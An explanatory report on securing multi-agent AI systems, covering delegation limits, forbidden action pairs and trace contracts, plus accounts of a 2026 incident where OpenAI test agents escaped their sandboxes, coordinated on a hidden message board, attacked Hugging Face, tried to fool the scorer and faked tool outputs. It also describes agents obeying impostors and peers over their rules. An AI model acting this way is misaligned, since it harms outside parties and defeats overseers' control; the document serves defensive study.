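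Muruaga tested the program on 99 delegation scenarios at depths of two to eight hops. The gateway was supposed to allow the action in 23 scenarios and refuse it in the other 76, for instance because an agent asked for a wider scope or presented an expired authorisation. All 99 gave the expected result. Muruaga wrote the model, the program and the tests, so this is evidence only that the program matches the mathematics in the cases Muruaga thought of. The scenarios aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. No computer has checked the proofs, although this one is easy to check by hand.

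### When one agent delegates to several at once

Muruaga's theorem follows a single line of agents, but an intake agent may well call several others in parallel. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, show why limiting each hop separately isn't enough. Suppose an agent with $2,000 left opens three payment calls at once, each capped at what its parent has left. Each call can spend $2,000, which makes $6,000 in total, even though no hop widened anything. Their remedy is to treat the budget as something the parent must divide:

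parent's own share + sum of the children's shares ≤ parent's remaining budget

The software has to reserve each share as it opens the call, or two children could claim the same money.

They also prove that authority shrinks no more than necessary. When two policies are combined, the result contains only restrictions that at least one of them required. This complements Muruaga's theorem, which an agent with no authority at all would satisfy. In the same algebra, requirements for human approval accumulate along the delegation chain, so an agent that needs approval for an action can't remove that requirement by delegating the action to another agent.

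The insurer might also want a delegation to apply only under certain conditions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegations that are valid only in one region, only before a certain time, or only if a set number of people approve. Its software evaluates the chain continuously while the agents run, so an authorisation that was valid at the start of a case may have lapsed by the time of payment.

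### Two permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Suppose the insurer lets one agent read customer files and send emails. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent email a customer's file to a stranger. A gate that checks one action at a time will approve both the reading and the sending.

Muruaga's X is meant to prevent this. The gateway records which types of action have occurred in the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one forbidden pair, no sequence of approved actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The proof is by contradiction. Such a sequence would have to contain a forbidden pair, but the gateway would have recorded the first action in that pair and blocked the second.

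This guarantee holds only if the list is complete and stays fixed during the session, and the gateway handles one action at a time. Completeness is the hardest of these conditions to meet. On InjecAgent, a public set of simulated attacks, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was removed from the list.

Some forbidden outcomes take three or more steps, no two of which form a forbidden pair. Muruaga therefore also allows rules that forbid longer sequences in a particular order. The rule for pairs ignores order, so it would also block an agent that emailed a customer before opening the file, although nothing could have leaked.

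A bigger difficulty is that legitimate tasks often need both actions. The insurer's agent has to read the file and then email the customer the decision. Muruaga lets whoever starts the session declare that the task needs both, which removes that pair from the list. But then the rule no longer protects the sessions in which an agent handles both a file and an email. The insurer would need a narrower rule, such as allowing email only to the address on the customer's file.

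Muruaga also tested the system on AgentDojo. The test program inserted the attacker's tool call itself, right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on how well an attack could persuade the model. Without the gateway, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data or money out succeeded, depending on the environment and type of attack. With it, none did. The gateway also cut the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to destroy data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to alter it. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task.

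Across 949 combinations of task and attack, the protection reduced the share of user tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 if a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. The drop was largest in the bank environment, from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals. This is a concern for the insurer, whose agents mostly read and pay bills.

Muruaga designed another set of attacks, and only one got through. It spread its steps over two sessions, which worked because the gateway's memory resets with each session. If the insurer treats every case as a new session, it needs a separate record that covers all cases.

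Tripathi and colleagues instead judge a sequence one action at a time. They call an agent reliable only if every action on its path to the goal passes checks on identity, data, tools, memory, budget, approval and evidence, among other things. The state behind these checks changes as the agent works, so an action that passes at step 2 may fail at step 20. The definition doesn't list forbidden combinations of actions, so it catches an agent reading a file and then emailing it only if one of the checks accounts for what the agent has already read.

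A series of acceptable actions can break a rule without including any suspicious combination. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which nobody attacks the system. In the first, an agent that schedules capacity on a 5G network repeatedly moves a little capacity away from the emergency services. Each change passes its local check, but together they cause the network to miss a mandatory recovery time. In the second, a medical example, an agent speeds up several discharges that are each justified, but together they break a rule about the total period of observation.

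A list of forbidden pairs can't express these rules, because an agent breaks them by repeating an ordinary action too often. Lotfi and colleagues want software to check the whole trajectory against the written policies that govern the work, but they offer no mechanism. They note that existing tools mostly check single actions, and that those that track changes over time depend on handwritten rules. An insurer can still write such a rule for a known risk, for instance a daily limit on payments to any one plumber.

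### Contracts on the record of a run

The insurer also has rules about what must happen, such as checking that the policy covers the damage before every payment. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, write such rules as contracts, which are yes-or-no tests that a program applies to a run's trace.

An ordinary log doesn't record enough for these checks, so each entry in the trace includes the acting agent and its role, the action, its result, and links to the evidence behind it. A step contract checks one entry, for example to confirm that the payment agent may call a given service with given values. A trace contract checks all entries up to the current step. One template requires a verification within the h steps before any action with outside effects. Another requires the amount of unfinished work to fall at least once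 in every w steps unless the run ends, which catches agents that hand a job back and forth endlessly.

Suppose a run on case 4471 goes like this:

1. The intake agent reads the invoice.
2. It asks the records agent whether the policy covers burst pipes.
3. The records agent's database times out.
4. The intake agent asks the payment agent to pay $1,400.
5. The payment agent calls the payment service.

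Under the contract, a payment may go ahead only if the records agent has said "yes" in the previous five steps. The program checks the contract after every step. It holds for steps 1 to 4 and fails at step 5, so step 5 is the first violation and the payment agent is responsible. If the program checks the proposed call before it executes, it can also block the payment.

The method can locate a fault only as precisely as the contracts allow, so the first violating step may come after the actual mistake. Here the intake agent made the mistake at step 4, when it requested a payment without an answer. A second contract, on payment requests between agents, would have failed at that step.

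The software stores the random seed, the tools' outputs, the documents the agents retrieved and any faults the tester introduced. An engineer can then replay the run to reproduce the failure without touching a real database, and repeat the test after each change to the system. The replay is exact only if the model gives the same output for the same seed and input, which an insurer that rents its model should check. After a change to the prompt, the agent may also make calls that have no stored answer.

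Fault injection lets a tester cause faults deliberately rather than wait for a real database to time out. The tester introduces faults, such as a delay, a missing field or an out-of-date answer, where the agents meet outside services, retrieved documents or shared memory. Paduraru and colleagues require the system to detect the fault within w steps and respond within a further w′ steps, for instance by trying again or asking a person. The final output must still satisfy every contract. They call this containment, in a different sense from keeping an agent inside its boundary. The run above fails because the intake agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

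They also propose searching for the smallest disturbance that breaks a contract, where every altered word and every fault adds to the disturbance's size. They report no experiments yet, so it is not yet known how many faults the method would find that ordinary testing would miss.

### The permission can survive when the task doesn't

Suppose the claims manager asks the intake agent to pay the kitchen claim once the plumber confirms the repair is finished. The intake agent passes this on as "pay the kitchen claim", and the payment agent pays. Permissions narrowed correctly at each step, but the intake agent dropped the manager's condition.

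Small losses like this add up. If each handover has a 98% chance of preserving the task, and errors are independent, the task has about a 90% chance of surviving five handovers (0.98⁵) and about an 82% chance of surviving ten. The 98% is only an illustration, and errors are unlikely to be independent if the agents run on the same model. An agent might restore a condition missing from a summary if it also receives the original request, but it can't do so from the summary alone.

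*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, accordingly treats delegation as more than passing on a permission. Its framework also covers who is responsible and accountable, what each party's role is, whether the intent is clear and how the parties come to trust each other. An access token can show that the payment agent was allowed to pay, but not who is accountable for the mistake if the repair was never finished.

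In *SentinelAgent*, Patil (2026) tries to check the task itself at every handover. The motivating example is a government benefits claim that passes from an intake agent to a contractor's records agent and then to an agent that recommends a decision. The last agent recommends refusal because a laboratory value was misread, and nobody can tell at which step this happened.

In SentinelAgent, a central service must approve every handover. It enforces six fixed properties, among them that authority narrows, that an auditor can retrace the chain, and that agents make only listed calls and return only listed types of output. The seventh property, that the subtask still serves the original goal, is only probabilistic. The service checks it in three stages:

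1. A keyword filter rejects requests that contain words such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, compares the subtask with the user's original goal.
3. If the model finds a contradiction but the request contains ordinary working words such as "verify" and nothing on the suspicious list, the service overrules the model.

Comparing each subtask with the original goal, rather than with the previous agent's version of it, is a good choice because it stops small changes from accumulating unnoticed. The third stage exists because the model often mistook a change of topic for a contradiction, but it also means that wording can decide the result.

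| What Patil tested | Malicious requests caught |
|---|---|
| Comparison model as supplied | 1.7% |
| The same model after training on 190 government examples | 88.3% |
| Intent check against carefully reworded attacks | 13% (3 of 23) |
| Limits on calls and outputs, without the intent check | 100% (150 of 150) |
| All three together | 100% (150 of 150) |

The 13% is based on so few attacks that the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 32%, and even 32% would be poor. The 88.3% comes from cross-validation, in which Patil repeatedly trained the model on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Training also raised the model's own false alarm rate to 12.3%, which the third stage then corrected.

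The perfect score is little evidence that the intent check helps, because the system also reached 100% without it. Patil argues for keeping the check because it stops some attacks before the agent receives any authority. Patil also acknowledges designing each attack so that one of the three checks could catch it, and that a benchmark from independent adversaries would be stronger evidence.

There may be no complete fix. One of Patil's examples is a request to "generate statistical summary of claim denial patterns". At an insurer, this could be part of a quality review or of a plan to refuse more claims, and checking the wording alone can't show which purpose the sender has.

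### What an agent declares and what it does

An agent that delegates also has to choose a suitable recipient. Under Agent2Agent, a widely used protocol for communication between agents, each agent has an "agent card" that lists its skills. Lotfi and colleagues point out that nobody has to verify these cards, so a malicious agent could claim skills it lacks and return invented results.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether agents behave as their cards describe. In its example, the card describes a weather agent that looks up current conditions. AgentTrust sends the agent requests within its declared skill (the weather in Paris), requests clearly outside it (scheduling a meeting) and near misses (how much snow Boston had last winter). A language model scores each answer. If AgentTrust has access to the agent's trace, it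 also checks which tools the agent called and lowers the score if they don't fit.

The trace matters because an agent can refuse a request after calling a tool it never declared. AgentTrust gives such an agent a trust score of zero. An agent can also answer from memory when it should have looked something up. The insurer's records agent might skip opening the customer's policy and reply that home policies usually cover burst pipes. The agent would have violated no permission, and its answer might be right, but the answer wouldn't be evidence of what this customer's policy covers.

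Red Hat reports that violations cluster around the near misses, but gives no counts. It also concedes that using one language model to judge another is circular, since the two may share faults. So far the tool tests only single exchanges, so it can't show whether an agent drifts from its declared role over a long job.

### Where the proofs depend on judgement

A proof about permissions starts from facts that someone or something has to supply, such as whether a file is confidential. Tripathi and colleagues split the risk accordingly:

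P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

Their theorems address only the last term. In their evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. The 5.2% it missed don't contradict the theorems, because a gateway can apply a rule correctly and still miss a violation if the file is mislabelled.

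Muruaga's results include a clear example of this. On the Agent Security Bench benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the labelling program had classed two data-export tools as "write" instead of "send". A rule already on the list would have blocked all 60 if the tools had been labelled correctly.

For the insurer, the checks divide roughly as follows:

| Question | What decides it | What the insurer can claim |
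|---|---|---|
| Is the payment agent's scope within the intake agent's? | comparison of sets | exact, if every call goes through the gateway |
| Has a forbidden combination occurred in this session? | stored history | exact, if the list is complete and the labels are right |
| Is this document confidential? | a person or a model | a measured error rate |
| Does the subtask still match the manager's request? | a model | a measured detection rate, which may collapse under rewording |
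| Does the records agent keep to its declared skill? | a model and the trace | a result for the requests tested |

A model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified design can reach, found no violation of Patil's six fixed properties in about 2.7 million states. This is strong evidence about the design at that size, but the running service could still contain a programming error.

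The insurer can still use the weaker checks safely if a model's verdict can only take authority away. Muruaga's declared intent mostly works this way. It can't add a resource or an action to an agent's scope, but it can waive a forbidden pair. Tripathi and colleagues likewise let risk estimates rank the permitted actions or trigger a review, but never authorise an action that a fixed rule forbids. A wrong verdict may then cause a delayed claim or a missed warning, but it doesn't change the limits on what the payment agent can reach.

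## Separate test runs that began to cooperate at OpenAI

Access tokens and limits on delegated authority apply to agents that someone has connected on purpose. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that its test environment was closed and that each run was independent of the others.

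The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a weakness in a given program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but all of them were permitted to fetch software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network. The agents got out through this service. They could also leave text on it for other agents to read, so the agents were neither contained nor separate from each other, as had been assumed.

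### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the warning signs and the decisions that staff made at the time.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | In a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own. | The report mentions no response. |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet, partly with the help of the messages. An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access. | The run-up to July shows no escalation to the leaders in charge of incidents. |
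| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board. | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashed the package service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. |
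| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board. | The report mentions no response. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face. | OpenAI didn't notice. |
| 19–20 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI's own network. | Staff stopped the tests and, the next day, linked them to the attack. |

The alert on 27 June is the clearest missed opportunity. The monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the message board, but the run continued, and the attack began two weeks later. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff didn't stop the run. Strange network traffic from a hacking test can look like the test working as intended, and the responders may not have known what another team had seen in May.

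According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance, so the response concentrated on security faults in one service. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but didn't change what the internal model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while the first board existed, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply in one of its training runs. Agents had a new board about a day after the tests resumed.

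Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until about a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI discovered its role in the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

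By then, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were still active inside OpenAI. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

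OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined. Those that did were usually stuck on tasks that may have no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

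The agents divided up the work and took orders from coordinators. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, which would make this a large-scale interaction effect.

Some agents also treated one another's instructions as authorisation. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that had doubts about attacking an outside company went ahead after another agent told it to. The incident has since inspired an experiment on this kind of pressure. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began to publish keys for signing their messages. Like signed handovers in a delegation chain, the signatures could show which agent had sent an order, but not whether it had the authority to give it.

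#### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read ExploitGym's published paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead described the attack as a search for the test's answers.

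This is an inference from what the agents wrote while reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had a language model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and didn't have time to check its work closely. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. Interest in the scorer was therefore probably the main motive, but not the only one. OpenAI's own reports, published the same day, put more weight on the search for solutions.

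The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so they could have received full marks without attacking anyone. These agents already had the answers, so locking answers away may not remove the reason to cheat.

Some agents falsified their own records because of what they believed about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool outputs in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The fakes they found were small, obvious trials, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts they received. Either way, a tester needs at least one record that the agent can't affect.

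#### The limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three two-day visits. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data they saw dates from 7 July or later. They therefore didn't examine the first messages in May or the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network.

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym contributed. It left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, and the planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment for the assessment.

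OpenAI also chose what data to provide, and the first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check its coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and found a likely author in the set for 99 of them. The Wilson interval for the share of messages from agents missing from the set is 0.2% to 5.4%, so the later findings are based on nearly complete data for that week.

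No one could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they concede that they might not have noticed if it had lied. The counts of agents and messages are probably accurate to the nearest hundred or thousand, but the accounts of the agents' goals deserve more caution.

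### Why connected runs are weaker evidence

If a tester makes 1,200 runs and sees no violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.25% on the violation rate, but only if the runs are independent. At OpenAI, about 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. The share then quickly rose above 90%. Hundreds of agents had joined the attack because of one discovery, so counting each as a separate trial would be badly misleading.

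Statisticians have a standard correction for this. Score each run 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and let σ² be the variance of a single score. If every pair of runs has the same correlation r, the average of n scores has variance

(nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent runs would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

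m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,200 runs and r = 0.05, m is 1,200/60.95, or about 20. This is only an illustration, because neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators give a correlation for OpenAI's runs.

| Correlation r | Effective runs out of 1,200 | Approximate upper bound after no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 546 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 14% |
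| 0.2 | 5 | 45% |

The bounds are rough because the correction is derived for the variance of an average, while the rule of three applies when no events are observed. But they show that a correlation too small to notice can remove most of the information a large test would otherwise provide.

Adding runs to the same environment barely helps, because m approaches 1/r as n grows. With r = 0.05, even a million connected runs count as only about 20 independent ones. Dividing the runs into sealed groups helps much more, because only runs in the same group can affect one another. If the tester splits the 1,200 runs into 60 groups of 20, m rises to 1,200/(1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 615. Even if all the runs in a group always behaved identically, the tester would still have 60 independent results.

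Correcting the sample size can't repair the other kind of damage. ExploitGym is supposed to measure what one agent can do, but an agent that reads another's discoveries may do things it would not have managed alone. Its result then reflects the work of a group that the tester didn't know existed. The same would be true if an insurer tested its intake agent on 300 cases at once and the copies could leave notes for one another in a shared folder.

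### How to test whether runs are separate

The insurer can look for the connections that OpenAI missed before it counts any results.

The tester starts with shared services that agents can write to, and lists everything that two runs can both reach, such as a document store or a test database. One run then leaves a harmless, unique marker wherever it can, and another looks for it. The search should include places not designed for messages. It has to be repeated after every repair, because OpenAI's agents found a new place to write once the old one was gone. Giving each run its own disposable copy of a service removes the channel.

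Shared credentials are easier to find. OpenAI had deliberately given many runs the same credential for the package service. When runs share a credential, the credential in a log entry doesn't identify which run acted. Staff also can't cut off one run without cutting off the rest. The tester should try one run's credential from inside another run, where it should fail, and then pick some log entries at random and trace each to a single run.

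A monitor that checks one run at a time might detect only an agent saving an odd file, so the tester also needs to look for patterns across runs. Warning signs include several runs contacting the same unusual address, containing the same strange text or changing behavior at about the same time. The tester can check more directly by running the same tasks twice, first with each agent alone in a fresh environment and then with all of them in parallel. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the runs are probably affecting one another. The tester can also plant two agents told to cooperate and see whether the monitor detects them.

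The last test is whether an alert actually stops a run. The tester repeats the harmless forbidden request from the boundary test, without warning the on-call staff, and records four times:

1. when the violation happens
2. when an alert reaches a person
3. when that person decides what to do
4. when the last connected agent stops acting

The fourth time matters most, and it should cover any run the first agent could have influenced. Staff must also revoke credentials and remove leftover files. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind.

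The required response time depends on how quickly the harm happens. On 11 July, the agents' message board contained working Hugging Face credentials 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak from its servers. A response that took an hour would have been too slow to prevent that, but quick enough to interrupt most of what followed. The insurer's payments take seconds, so it can't rely on a person to react in time. If its drills show that a shutdown takes 40 minutes, it could hold every payment for an hour so staff can still cancel the bad ones.

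On 27 June, however, staff looked at a real warning and let the run continue, so the problem was their decision, not their speed. Some drills should use ambiguous alerts, and the tester should record what people decide as well as how long they take. A rule that pauses the run unless someone can show that the alert is false would rightly put the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

### What OpenAI changed and what outsiders have checked

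OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. Its other changes address both failed assumptions, but several were unfinished when it published its reports on 26 August.

| Change | Weakness it addresses | Status on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| No package service in the research sandboxes | Open environment, shared writing | Done |
| High-risk code runs only in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control | Open environment | Required, with work continuing |
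| Monitoring of the reasoning and actions of capable models in all training and tests with tools | Nobody watching the runs | Required, with some work still paused |
| Staff pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Alerts that stop nothing | In force |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert | Alerts that stop nothing | In development |
| A tool to halt every run of one type at once | Slow shutdown across runs | In development |
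| Written severity levels, including for unauthorised contact between runs | Warnings that don't reach decision-makers | In development |

The 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June if staff had classed the alert as severe, because the alert was genuine. The severity levels needed to decide this were still in development. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, so about an hour could pass between spotting it and pausing the run.

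OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, and catching the same behaviour again is easier than catching something new. OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses in its products. It calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of runs.

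Outsiders have confirmed parts of the story. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's separate investigation found the same outside account and a server name belonging to OpenAI, which makes the link between the two hard to doubt. The developer of the package service helped reproduce the faults and check the repairs. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the main findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's side. Forlini notes that OpenAI still hasn't published the exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues report that the prompt told agents to use only the intended weakness, but readers can't check what it said about outside systems.

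The new controls have had much less scrutiny. OpenAI's report cites no outside test of them, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess them. More information may come from the authorities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

According to The Decoder, METR has said that a fuller investigation would involve trying to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and assessing whether the developer's fixes address the causes. METR expects this could take weeks or months, compared with the six days its staff spent at OpenAI.

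## Agents under pressure from people and from other agents

In a message that OpenAI later published, one agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, but decided to continue because the task seemed impossible and its peers were doing it. Social pressure like this is more open than hijacking. Someone asks, insists, sets a bad example, pretends to be the boss or offers a favour, and the agent has to work out whose wishes to follow. The insurer's agents could face it from an angry customer, a plumber in a hurry or each other.

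Two studies from 2026 deliberately put agents under this kind of pressure. In February, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying whatever they could think of against six agents, to find ways in which agents can fail. In November, AE Studio, an AI alignment research company, published results from a fixed scenario that it had run 181 times to count how often agents failed in one particular way.

### Six agents in a shared chat

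In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues built six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, email and a computer. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions.

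Each agent also had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command. It had an email account and could talk on Discord, a group chat service, with its owner, the researchers and in some cases other agents. Its memory consisted of text files that the software fed back to the model at every turn. The agent could edit all of these files, including those containing its operating instructions.

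The researchers were free to impersonate people, invent emergencies or waste the agents' resources. They produced eleven case studies, along with several failed attacks.

The setup went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and call their system "homebrewed". Their findings therefore don't show how a carefully configured OpenClaw agent would behave. They are more relevant to a company that puts an agent in a channel with customers or contractors, because that setup is similar.

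### Taking orders from the wrong person

The agents mostly did what strangers asked. A researcher with no authority over the agents Doug and Mira asked them to run commands and to list, create and transfer files. They complied with most requests, including some that had no clear purpose and did not benefit their owner. Another researcher, claiming to be short of time, asked a third agent, Ash, for a list of recent emails. Ash handed over 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine emails between other people.

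In a third test, the researchers planted a fictional owner's bank account and Social Security numbers in the mailbox that Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when someone asked for the whole email instead, it supplied the email with the number unredacted. Doug similarly disclosed its owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting with the owner.

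These refusals seem to have depended much more on how suspicious the request sounded than on what the answer would reveal. At the insurer, a records agent might refuse to read out a customer's bank details but then forward the claim form that contains them. Christoph Riedl, who co-wrote the study, told Northeastern Global News that the agents had little common sense and did especially badly when several users wanted conflicting things.

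The agents acted as confused deputies when they handed over the emails. Access tokens would have helped, because a mail service that required the requester's own permission would not have released the emails, however urgent the request sounded.

### An impostor in a new channel

One researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed and refused again.

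The impostor succeeded in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the display name as proof of identity. Ash then deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations. It also accepted a new name and gave the impostor administrative access.

Ash could check an identity, since it had done so in the first channel, and it would have passed a test confined to that channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions so that it is available in every conversation. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes requests by email needs another way to recognise its owner. The check would also still depend on the model, so the insurer would do better to have software verify who is asking before a privileged request reaches the agent.

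### How one agent's habits reach another

Shapira and colleagues report seeing unsafe practices spread between agents. A harmless case shows how this can happen. An agent called Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach another agent, Mira. Doug's instructions didn't work at first because the two agents had different software installed. Mira identified the difference, and the two adapted the method over several messages until Mira could download papers too.

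That process works whether or not the practice is safe. An agent that can edit its own instructions could also save an unsafe one there and follow it in later conversations, even when the agent that taught it is no longer involved.

The security company Check Point has measured a simpler kind of spread, in which an agent only sees what its teammates do (Laurmaa, *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*). An agent on a finance team had to complete a report that required a file from a folder its instructions told it not to open. The right response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers.

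The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate reversed its position on the rule. The rate rose to 74% when four teammates first agreed to follow the rule and then reported opening the folder, and to 98% with eight such teammates.

In a separate series, when teammates instead argued that the agent should break the rule, its violation rate fell from a baseline of 33% to between 9% and 17%. Laurmaa suggests that an argument is easier to recognise as pressure than a change of mind, which looks like new information.

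In a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. One violation could therefore make others more likely and spread through a team. The size of the effect is probably not typical, because the researchers tuned the task so that the agent broke the rule about half the time, which made it easy to sway. They tested only one model on one task, and Check Point sells software for controlling agents.

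The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. They may have been easy to influence because they were already inclined to misbehave. That can't explain the rise from 44% to 98% in Check Point's experiment, where every agent read the board.

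### Where the agents held out

The agents in the February study resisted several attacks. They refused to hand over their configuration files, and in one failed attack they recognised the signs of social engineering (manipulating someone into giving up access or information). One researcher tried to trap Ash in an endless task by asking it to watch its files until they stopped changing. This failed at first. Ash waited about three minutes, concluded that nothing more was happening and stopped.

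In one long confrontation, Ash resisted some of the pressure but failed to resist the rest. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected the offer and kept demanding more. Ash deleted names from its memory files, showed what it had removed, and agreed to leave the server. It refused to delete its whole memory file, even when another agent argued that it should.

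Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it answered whenever someone new spoke to it. The software gave it no way to ignore messages, so it couldn't have kept that promise. After more than an hour, Chris stepped in and told Ash that the server was its own, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

### What two weeks of probing can establish

Shapira and colleagues found at least ten significant security breaches. They didn't set out to estimate failure rates, and readers can't calculate them from the report because it lacks a count of attempts. Ten breaches would be a failure rate of 50% in 20 attempts, but 0.5% in 2,000.

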